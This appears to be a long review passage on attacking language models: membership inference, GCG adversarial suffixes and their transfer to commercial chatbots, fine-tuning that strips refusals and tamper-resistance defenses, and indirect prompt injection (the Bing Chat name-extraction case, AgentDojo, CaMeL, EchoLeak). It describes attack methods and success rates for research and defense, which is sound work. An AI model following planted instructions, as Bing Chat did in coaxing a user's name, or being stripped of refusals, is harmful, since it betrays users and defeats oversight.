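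Several earlier papers had reported much better results. Many of them studied models with undisclosed training data, so the researchers had to assemble the sets of members and non-members themselves. They often took older texts as probable members and texts written after the model's training as certain non-members. But texts from different years differ in ways unrelated to the model. If the older set ends in 2022 and the newer one starts in 2023, a program that looks for the string "2023" will sort many of the texts correctly without querying the model.

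In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) found that simple methods that never consulted a model did better than the best membership inference attacks on eight published evaluation sets. The attacks may still detect membership, but those evaluations can't show that they do. Rando and colleagues, two of whom worked on that paper, trace the problem to companies' decisions not to disclose training data, which leave researchers without properly matched texts to compare.

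A better evaluation would train the same model twice, once with the text and once without it, and compare how the two models respond to it. Rando and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models because of the cost. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind and several universities, did something close to it at a smaller scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, they trained many reference models of up to a billion parameters on different samples of a public data set. An attacker with such models can estimate how a model responds to a text that was in its training data and to one that wasn't.

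This stronger attack beat guessing, so the earlier failures on Pythia were partly due to weak attacks. But in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attack also requires training many models on data resembling the target's, which few attackers could afford for a model the size of GPT-4.

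### The missing tests on production services

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on commercial language models, lists 25 classes of attack with representative studies of each. For 22 of them, including training-data extraction but not membership inference, at least one of those studies tested a production service.

Extraction and membership inference attacks both concern secret training data, but they need different proof. Nasr and colleagues could demonstrate extraction from ChatGPT because a 4,000-character match with a web page is convincing without OpenAI's confirmation. A membership inference attack on ChatGPT would produce guesses that only OpenAI could check. The attacks in the review's list also rely on log-probabilities, which several companies have since restricted.

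Researchers could run a limited test by using passages already extracted from ChatGPT as known members of its training data. In a related test, Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages it had earlier reproduced. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. Ordinary queries can therefore fail to reveal text that ChatGPT has certainly memorized, and a test that relies on them will make it look safer than it is. The extracted passages still can't replace the training data, because extraction selects the ones the model memorized best, and an attack that recognizes them may fail on a typical page.

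Testing on Pythia also leaves out everything a company builds around its model. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that output filters and the removal of duplicates from training data can reveal membership even when the model itself does not. For example, if a service, unlike Pythia, blocks any answer that copies its training data, an attacker can infer from a blocked answer that the text was in that data.

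One reply is that researchers have been looking for leaks in the wrong data. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and revealing that a model was trained on a particular web page seldom harms anyone. Companies also fine-tune models on smaller collections, which may include medical conversations or customer records. Zhou and colleagues conclude that this data is at greater risk, because there is less of it and the model trains on it repeatedly. Researchers can also study it more rigorously, since anyone who fine-tunes an open model knows exactly which texts they used and has enough compute to repeat the training without one of them.

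Huang and colleagues provide some support. They estimated the share of women among the patients in a chatbot's training data. When they had fine-tuned a model on both the patients' and the doctors' words, an attacker could do this by having it generate many conversations and counting the women in them, without log-probabilities or any data of her own. But this attack reveals a property of the whole data set, not whether one patient's conversation was in it, and the researchers attacked models that they had fine-tuned themselves.

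The reply is plausible, but the evidence from production services cannot confirm it. The text that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT appears to come from pretraining, but their method could hardly have found anything else. They identified memorized text by matching it against public data sets, so they would have found no match for a private record from the fine-tuning data and counted it as invented.

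## Downloadable Llama models: gradient attacks and defenses against retraining

Pythia gave privacy researchers training data they could check, but it was of little use for studying jailbreaks because EleutherAI had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. The companies behind chatbots that did refuse, such as ChatGPT and Claude, kept the weights secret. At the start of 2023, researchers could compute gradients on very few capable chatbots.

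In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a copy that anyone could download. Other groups soon turned LLaMA into chatbots by training it further. Vicuna was trained on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared online, and Guanaco on dialogues written by volunteers. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted its license. The release included chat versions that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests.

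The leak was not Meta's decision, and academics may not have needed it, since they could apply for the weights. But from March 2023 on, nobody could assume that only approved researchers had them. So besides letting academics compute gradients, the releases made it reasonable to worry about someone who downloads a model and changes it.

### Gradient search against chatbots

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GCG attack. The paper appeared on July 27, nine days after Llama 2's release, and included an attack on the smallest Llama 2 chatbot.

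People had been writing jailbreaks by hand, which took ingenuity. GCG instead searches automatically for a suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. The search tries to make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to answer. For a single request, this is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, with an agreeable opening as the target text. Zou and colleagues wanted one suffix that would work for many requests and on many models, so they added up the losses and looked for the suffix s that makes the total smallest:

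Σ over models m, Σ over requests x: −log Pₘ(agreeable opening | x, s)

Suppose the search uses one request and two models. With the current suffix, the first model gives the agreeable opening a probability of 1 in 10 and the second gives it 1 in 1,000. Their losses are 2.3 and 6.9, for a total of 9.2. Changing the suffix so that the second probability rises to 1 in 100 lowers the total to 6.9, even if the first model's probability stays the same. The search therefore favors suffixes that work on both models, and the researchers hoped that these would also work on models they could not inspect.

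The researchers had the weights of both models they attacked. They built a suffix using 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. It succeeded on 98% of those with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and on 84% with the Llama 2 chatbot of the same size.

Most of the method was older than the models. Zou and colleagues describe it as a careful combination of existing parts, and its search is a slightly modified version of AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. When they ran AutoPrompt with the same objective and the same 25 requests, it also reached 98% on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama 2. The older search was therefore enough to break Vicuna once it had the right objective, but Llama 2 required a better search.

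The researchers suggest that nobody had done this earlier because attacks on text models had mostly targeted classifiers, and because models had only recently become powerful enough for harmful answers to be worth extracting. The AutoPrompt result fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the targets had not been available.

### Transfer to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude

The result that drew the most attention concerned commercial models, which the researchers could not inspect. They built two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on the Vicuna and Guanaco models together, and they also joined all three into one long suffix. Then they sent 388 harmful requests to the commercial models.

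| Model | Request alone | Best single short suffix | Any of the four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the four suffixes worked, which raises the success rate substantially. If four independent attempts each succeed 40% of the time, at least one succeeds 87% of the time. This count reflects what an attacker can do, since nothing stops a customer from trying four times, but the figures cannot be compared with those of a paper that allows one attempt. The attack on PaLM 2 had even more chances to succeed, because the researchers sampled eight answers for each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of them complied.

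Zou and colleagues suggest one of several possible explanations for the differences between the models. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and research on image models had already shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its copy. They proposed testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. If they are right, the 86.6% is due as much to how Vicuna was made as to the weakness of commercial chatbots.

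Filters may also have helped Claude resist the attacks. The researchers note that the Claude chat website seemed to screen requests before they reached the model, while the API did not.

As the search continued, the suffix kept improving on the open models, but its success on the commercial models rose for about the first half of the run and then fell, because the suffix had become too specialized to the open ones. An attacker who couldn't test on the target model wouldn't know when to stop searching.

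When the search failed to get GPT-3.5 to comply with a request, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording it by hand, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded.

Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attack before publishing and expected the exact strings to stop working. That would not end the attack, because anyone with Vicuna's weights could produce new strings without querying OpenAI.

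### Small Llama models as standard targets

Researchers soon needed a common way to compare jailbreaks. In February 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues published HarmBench, a collection of 510 harmful requests with code for using them to test attacks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues published JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, in March. *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 272 studies, counts 32 target models and 18 attacks in HarmBench's experiments, and four target models, four attacks and five defenses in JailbreakBench's. JailbreakBench's target models were Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

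HarmBench also uses a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to classify answers as harmful or not. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) still uses this classifier, so a model that Meta released in 2023 affects the results even when the experiments attack newer models.

Older target models have also stayed in use. *SALSA* (November 2026) builds its suffixes using the newer open models Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but its open targets are Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, three model families from 2023. Its closed targets are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

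There is a good argument for continuing to study old targets such as Llama 2, whose weights will be the same in ten years. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that academics should care less about setting records on proprietary models and more about results that others can check. A company may change its chatbot without telling anyone, as Rando and colleagues also complain, so a researcher who repeats an attack six months later may unknowingly be attacking a different model.

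But fixed weights alone don't make results comparable. Zou and colleagues reported a 98% success rate for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, and *SALSA* reports 21%. Hong and colleagues explain that such gaps can arise because a success rate depends on the target, the attacker's access, the choice of requests, the attack's settings and the method of judging the answers. They found that HarmBench's judge can even give different verdicts on the same answer, depending on how the researcher describes the harmful behavior to it. A rate may also be low because the attack garbled the request and the model failed to carry it out, in which case the low rate is little evidence of the model's safety.

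Access to weights gives researchers a weaker worst-case test for language models than for image classifiers. An attacker with gradients almost always succeeds against an image classifier, so a defense that survives has passed a hard test. Attacks on language models must choose among whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of substituting one for another. Schwinn and colleagues note that automatic attacks often fall well short of 100% success even on models without added defenses, and that people do better. Rando and colleagues write that the field once found its strongest attacks by white-box search but now gets many of its best ones from human experts. So a failed GCG attack on Llama 2 is weaker evidence that a defense works than a failed gradient attack on an image classifier would be.

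The small models are still useful despite both problems. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball and Hasrati (2025) studied why some suffixes work on models and requests they weren't built for. They measured a direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusing. Suffixes transferred better when the request alone activated this direction weakly and when the suffix pushed the activations strongly away from it. Large shifts in unrelated directions were also associated with transfer, while similarity in meaning between two requests mattered little. This kind of work requires access to a model's activations, so only OpenAI could check whether the findings explain what happens inside GPT-5.

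### Weak transfer to newer closed models

Later measurements suggest that the 2023 results were unusually favorable to the attacker. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes built with GCG succeeded on 15.5% of attempts against GPT-3.5 and 17.0% against GPT-4. Zou and colleagues had reported 86.6% and 46.9%, though with four attempts per request. Even their best single short suffix had succeeded two to three times as often as the 2025 suffixes. OpenAI's updates, the choice of requests and the way responses were judged could each account for some of the difference.

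*TAO-Attack* (2026) complicates the idea that GPT-3.5 had simply become harder to attack. Using an improved search, it built one suffix on Vicuna that had an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models remained low. The original result and this pattern could both be explained by Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations, but the pattern could also arise if GPT-3.5 was the oldest and least protected model tested. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

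The newest study, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), tested a different kind of attack, which uses strings meant to make an AI agent follow instructions planted in the material it reads. The researchers built the strings with GCG on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tried them on seven other models. The strings worked about a quarter of the time on a Qwen model nearly 60 times larger, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for strings meant to work across many tasks.

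These percentages cover only cases in which the string had worked on the small Qwen model, so the failures on GPT-5 and Claude were failures to transfer. Jailbreaks could behave differently, because what makes a model ignore a planted instruction differs from what makes it refuse a harmful request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and companies have released several generations since. Still, the results from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that gradient attacks transfer to closely related models and to GPT-3.5, but mostly fail elsewhere. A high success rate on Llama 2 and Vicuna therefore gives little reason to expect the same on a current commercial model.

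The failure of one automatic attack does not show that a commercial model is safe, since people have often found attacks that automatic search missed.

### Attackers who retrain the model

Retraining is an odd attack to defend against by the standards of the older research. If someone downloads the network that a car uses to read stop signs and retrains it to misread them, only her copy changes, and the car still runs the original. Rando and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, where an attacker who was allowed to retrain the model would trivially succeed.

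An attacker who targets a language model wants its answers, so a copy of Llama 2 that no longer refuses is enough. Researchers found in 2023 that a handful of training steps could remove a chatbot's refusals. Customers of some companies could do something similar through a fine-tuning API, but the company could at least inspect the data they uploaded.

One response is to give up on protecting open models and decide only whether to release them. Another is to look for a safeguard that survives retraining, a property researchers call tamper resistance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) proposed the best-known method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR).

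Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and can train them however she likes, for example for 500 steps. They also assume she won't use a significant share of the computing power that the original training took, because with that much she could train her own model without safeguards. Their threat model covers only fine-tuning attacks, not jailbreaks.

TAR works by rehearsing the attack. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as one that makes the model forget dangerous material. Then the training program repeatedly makes a simulated attack of 64 steps, checks how much dangerous ability the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. A second term keeps the model useful:

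total loss = a × (danger after a simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The constants a and b set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, the training could succeed by ruining the model, since a model without any knowledge is also hard to misuse.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous information. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. They applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and then attacked it in up to 26 ways.

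| Topic | Without a defense | TAR, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 28.6% |

The best of the other defenses the researchers tried left the biology score at 61.3% after the attacks. In the biology version, TAR also lowered the score on general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. When the researchers used TAR to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, it helped only slightly. After retraining, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3.

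### Re-evaluations of tamper-resistant training

An early version of the TAR paper claimed that the safeguard resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim using the model and code that Tamirisa and colleagues had published.

Qi and colleagues reran three of the original attacks on the biology safeguard five times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered a score of about 45%. In the new runs, each attack's best result was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The original numbers were genuine, since they fell within the range of the new results, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best model.

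Averaging scores across attacks hides the same problem. Suppose nine of ten attacks on a defense leave the score at 25% and the tenth raises it to 70%. An attacker needs only the tenth, but the average is 29.5%, which makes the defense look successful. Qi and colleagues also found that 20 of the 28 attacks in the original biology test were variations on one kind of training with the same data.

Scores also depended on how the questions were asked. The first published TAR model scored at chance on the biology questions in the usual test format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the full answers, it scored above 45% without any retraining. A later TAR model fixed this weakness but had become too sensitive to harmless biology questions.

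The most important result is that training the TAR-treated model on text about ordinary biology, which it was supposed to remember anyway, largely restored its score on the dangerous questions. Unrelated text could not have restored knowledge that was gone, so TAR seems to have made the knowledge hard to reach rather than removing it.

The current version of the TAR paper cites this re-evaluation, thanks five of the people who carried it out for useful discussions, and claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". Criticism should work this way, but the claim is now much weaker than the one that first made the method attractive.

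Later tests covered more defenses. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, trying many settings for each. They rated the answers from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. This rule matters because careless retraining can make a model answer anything, but badly. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

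TAR reduced the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it lowered the model's score on the general-knowledge test from 0.45 to about 0.18. Most of the other defenses had little effect. In limited trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters had harmfulness scores close to or higher than those of smaller models in the same families, so there was no sign that size alone protects a model.

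The defenses did better against weaker attackers. *TamperBench* includes a milder attack that uses few training steps and only a little harmful data. After the researchers tuned one defense, Booster, it cut the resulting harmfulness on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer might value this protection, because companies often retrain open models for harmless purposes and weaken their refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues recommend stating such limits openly, as in the rating of safes, where a safe may be certified only to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

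Defending against retraining can also leave easier attacks open. Kuo and colleagues found that two simple attacks without retraining raised success rates on safeguarded open models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that researchers have defined tamper resistance too narrowly, because a person who runs a model on her own computer has easier options than training it. The release of Llama's weights gave attackers many options, but researchers concentrated on attackers who retrain the model, and this focus sent much defensive work in a questionable direction. Some work does address the other options. Kuo and colleagues propose an addition to the training that lowers the success of the two simple attacks by 10% to 20%, and *TamperBench* includes defenses that prepare a model for tampering with its internal activations.

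### Filtering the training data

Retraining cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. According to the paper, this was more than ten times what earlier defenses withstood, and the models' unrelated abilities did not suffer.

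*tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the biggest leap in the field so far. Part of the reason is that the attacker now has to train the model on the missing subject, which takes much more data and computation than extracting knowledge it already contains.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with a good collection of documents may therefore need the model to remember much less. Filtering is also poorly suited to harms that require no special knowledge. A model needs to understand insults to recognize them, and that understanding also lets it write them.

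The release of weights may have delayed research on filtering training data. Once Meta had published Llama, an academic group could add a safeguard to the finished model in days, which is how TAR and most of its rivals work. Filtering has to happen before training, so testing it means training new models from the beginning, at far greater cost. The released models that made tamper resistance an urgent problem therefore also made it easiest to study safeguards added after training, which have so far performed worst. But cost alone would have pushed researchers the same way, since few universities could have repeated the training even with Llama's training data.

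### OpenAI's retraining tests before the gpt-oss release

In August 2025, OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It could not assume that their refusals would survive retraining by others, so before the release it retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. They also trained it to solve hacking challenges as an agent. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. It was somewhat better at biology than existing open models, but not a large advance over them. OpenAI cites these findings as part of its reason for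 releasing the model.

This test assumes a much stronger attacker than most academic papers do, because OpenAI had its own training methods, plenty of computing power and complete knowledge of the model. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could remove a safeguard, while OpenAI assumed the attacker could and asked how much harm the resulting model could do.

The comparison with o3 depends on how well OpenAI succeeded in making gpt-oss dangerous. If outsiders later find a better way to train it, the estimate will turn out to be too low, and OpenAI can't recall the weights. In the comparison with other open models, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing, if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But withholding gpt-oss would not have taken the other models away from anyone.

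### How realistic an attacker with weights is in 2026

The objection that open models are much weaker than the ones OpenAI sells is much less persuasive now than it was in 2023. A 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI put open models 5 to 22 months behind closed ones on benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates a gap of about three months between the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best closed model on sale. Epoch AI estimates a larger gap in cybersecurity, of 6 to 7 months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

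A company that stops its customers from using a model for hacking may therefore gain about half a year before a downloadable model has a similar ability. Defenders can use that time to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, but it is short compared with the time that TAR and its re-evaluations took to appear.

There is also evidence that criminals use open models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency described the attacks as faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones. Open weights are therefore one of at least two options for attackers, and those who use them may not need to compute gradients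 or retrain the model.

Some research on attackers who have a model's weights is much more realistic than the rest. People clearly do download capable models and use them to cause harm. An attacker could also download a small model to find jailbreaks for a commercial one, but these jailbreaks transfer poorly to newer models, which suggests that she would do better to write them herself. Academic work on the first kind of attacker is nevertheless mostly about models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, because universities can afford to retrain those many times. The strongest open models are far larger. Retraining them costs more, which limits who can do it, but the result would be much more useful to a criminal than a modified Llama 3. There is also a gap in research on production services, where Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defenses less than half as often as attacks.

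The same open models may make safeguards easier to remove. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that an attacker doesn't need engineering skill if an AI system can do the work for her, so tamper resistance only raises her costs. A defense like TAR, which Qi and colleagues overcame with modest changes to the training, would then protect less as AI agents improve. Filtering would probably hold up better, because even an agent that is good at training models still has to find the missing information.

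## Assistants that read web pages and use tools: the attacker becomes a third party

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot, or downloads Llama and trains away its refusals, attacks a model they are using themselves. Zhou and colleagues write that jailbreak research assumes a malicious user and an honest provider. That assumption suited the first chatbots, which read only what their users typed. For example, Vice reported that Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its secret instructions and its codename, Sydney. This embarrassed Microsoft but put no other user at risk.

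Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, also searched the web and could read the page open in the user's browser. In March, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT retrieve documents and use other companies' services. Both products fed the model text written by strangers. A stranger could now attack an innocent user by putting instructions in a web page or an email that the user's assistant might read and act on, which is called indirect prompt injection.

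### The first tests of indirect prompt injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the attack. The researchers began their work before any such products existed. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, based on a guess at what companies might one day sell. It could search, open web pages, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes. The first version of the paper appeared in February 2023, the month Bing Chat launched.

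On the mock assistant, a planted email made the model forward the same email to the user's contacts, whose assistants could then spread it. Another injection made the model save the attacker's instructions in its notes. After a restart, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall their last conversation and it read the instructions again.

The researchers then tested Bing Chat. They hid instructions in web pages stored on their own computers so that nobody else would come across them. In one session, a researcher played a journalist, and the page told Bing Chat to find out the user's real name. Bing Chat asked about his plans and his work, and whether he wrote under a pen name. Once it had his name, it put the name into a link and urged him to click. The page had not told it which persuasion techniques to use. Requests that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them worked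 when they came from a page, which suggests that Microsoft had expected attacks to come from users.

The attack was less reliable on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Planted comments could influence its suggestions, but had much less effect inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office email and files. They did not measure success rates, because success is hard to define in an open-ended conversation. They report that many of their injections worked on the first try, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little skill the attack took.

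### An attacker who controls content

The scale from white-box to black-box ranks attackers by their access to the model. An attacker who plants text in a web page may not be able to query the model at all. She cannot control whether or when an agent reads the text, as *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) points out, and she usually doesn't see the answer. She would therefore rank below the weakest attacker on that scale. But the assistant that reads her text has the victim's permissions, so she may be able to search his email or spend his money.

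Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the "content injector" as a separate class of attacker, one who controls web pages, documents, emails or the responses of tools. They add that their classes of attacker are not ordered by strength. Content injection works because the company's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's text all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Developers can train a model to give them different weight, but nothing inside the model enforces the difference.

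### AgentDojo

The best-known test of this attack, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), came in June 2024, more than a year after the plugins. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools across the four settings. The agent gets a task from a user, such as paying a bill. The attacker has a goal of her own, such as having as much money as possible sent to her account, and the benchmark plants her text in something the agent has to read to do the user's task.

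Within each setting, the researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal. The workspace had 40 tasks and 6 goals, making 240 pairs, and the four settings had 629 pairs in total. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that the current version has more than 900. After each run, a program checks the simulated inbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

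Their main attack was a general-purpose message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. They varied what the attacker knew and tested each version on GPT-4o, which was then the best model they could test at length.

| How the message addressed the model and user | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No names | 45.8% |
| Both names correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user name | 23.2% |
| Wrong model name | 23.7% |

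Correct names added only two percentage points, while a wrong guess halved the success rate, so an attacker who is unsure does better to leave names out. Position mattered more, with text near the end of a tool's response succeeding up to 70% of the time. In the Slack setting, where the attacker wrote a large share of what the tools returned, the rate was 92%. These results fit the idea that this attacker's power comes mainly from controlling content, although names are only a small part of what she might know about a model.

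More capable models were often easier to attack in 2024. Weaker ones sometimes followed the injected instruction and then failed to carry it out.

### Defenses that separate instructions from data

One defense in AgentDojo made the agent choose its tools before it read anything untrusted. If the user asks for a summary of her email, the agent selects the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it, so an injected instruction to forward her messages has no effect. This defense cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true in 17% of cases, or when the agent can't tell in advance which tools it will need.

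CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and other researchers published in 2025, goes further. It builds on software developer Simon Willison's April 2023 proposal to use two models, one to plan and one to read. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the parts work together.

Suppose a user asks her assistant to send a report to Anna, whose address is in the meeting notes. The planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds Anna's address and sends the report there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address. If somebody has added "delete all files" to the notes, the second model may treat this as an instruction, but it can't add a step to the program.

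That person could still replace Anna's address with their own. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. Before the program sends anything, a policy checks the labels and allows or blocks the action. For example, the policy might block the program from sending a confidential report to an address taken from a document that outsiders can edit.

Because CaMeL leaves the models unchanged, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it to companies that rent a model and cannot retrain it. The paper also objects that programs written in CaMeL's restricted form of Python are hard to analyze in advance, which weakens the guarantees. The separation also gives little protection when the attacker only wants to change an answer. Debenedetti and colleagues described this problem in 2024, using the example of a hotel listing that contains instructions to recommend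 that hotel. The plan runs as written, but the user gets a bad recommendation.

Defenses can make an agent much less useful. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases so that the attack stayed on the user's topic, depended on a condition, and changed only details such as an amount or a recipient. They ran both sets on GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent low-cost OpenAI model. Every attack in the original cases failed, even without a defense. In the rewritten cases, seven attacks succeeded without a defense. With CaMeL, only one succeeded, but the agent completed just 11 of the 40 user tasks. With PromptArmor, which has a language model find and delete injected instructions, three attacks succeeded and the agent completed 36 tasks.

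On this small sample, CaMeL stopped two more attacks than PromptArmor, but the tradeoff was 25 unfinished tasks. The comparison may be unfair to CaMeL, because nobody tailored the attacks to either defense. An attacker who knows about PromptArmor can try to word her text so that its model fails to detect it, but wording alone cannot add a step to CaMeL's plan.

The failure of every original attack also matters for researchers who still test defenses on AgentDojo. If a model resists every attack in those 40 cases without a defense, getting the same result with one doesn't show that the defense works.

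### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

By 2025, thousands of companies were using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that Greshake and colleagues had been unable to test. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that the company Aim Security discovered in it.

The attacker had no account at the victim's company and could not query its Copilot. She could only email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and give an answer that caused confidential information to reach the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack had to get past a filter for injected instructions and two safeguards meant to keep data inside the company.

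Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly on June 11. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak is evidence that a deployed product was vulnerable, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

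Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. But *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in the same product, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which an email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link that the user had to click for the attack to work. In June 2025, researchers reported a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

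EchoLeak required detailed knowledge of Microsoft's filters and web settings, but not of the model's weights. An attacker could presumably have gained this knowledge by practicing on her own Copilot subscription. AgentDojo could not have included this attack because it checks the state of a simulated inbox or bank account, whereas EchoLeak leaked data when an ordinary program displayed Copilot's answer.

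### Email, browsers and computer control

Companies have since given agents control of web browsers, command lines and whole desktops, and researchers have built tests for each. Chang and colleagues compared nine of these benchmarks, including one for browser agents, one for agents that operate a screen, and two for attacks that persist in an agent's memory. LLMail-Inject, a collection of attacks on an email assistant, is large but narrow, with 208,095 attack texts and only four scenarios. Chang and colleagues sorted attacks by nine yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text is hidden from the user, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of properties appeared in none of the nine benchmarks.

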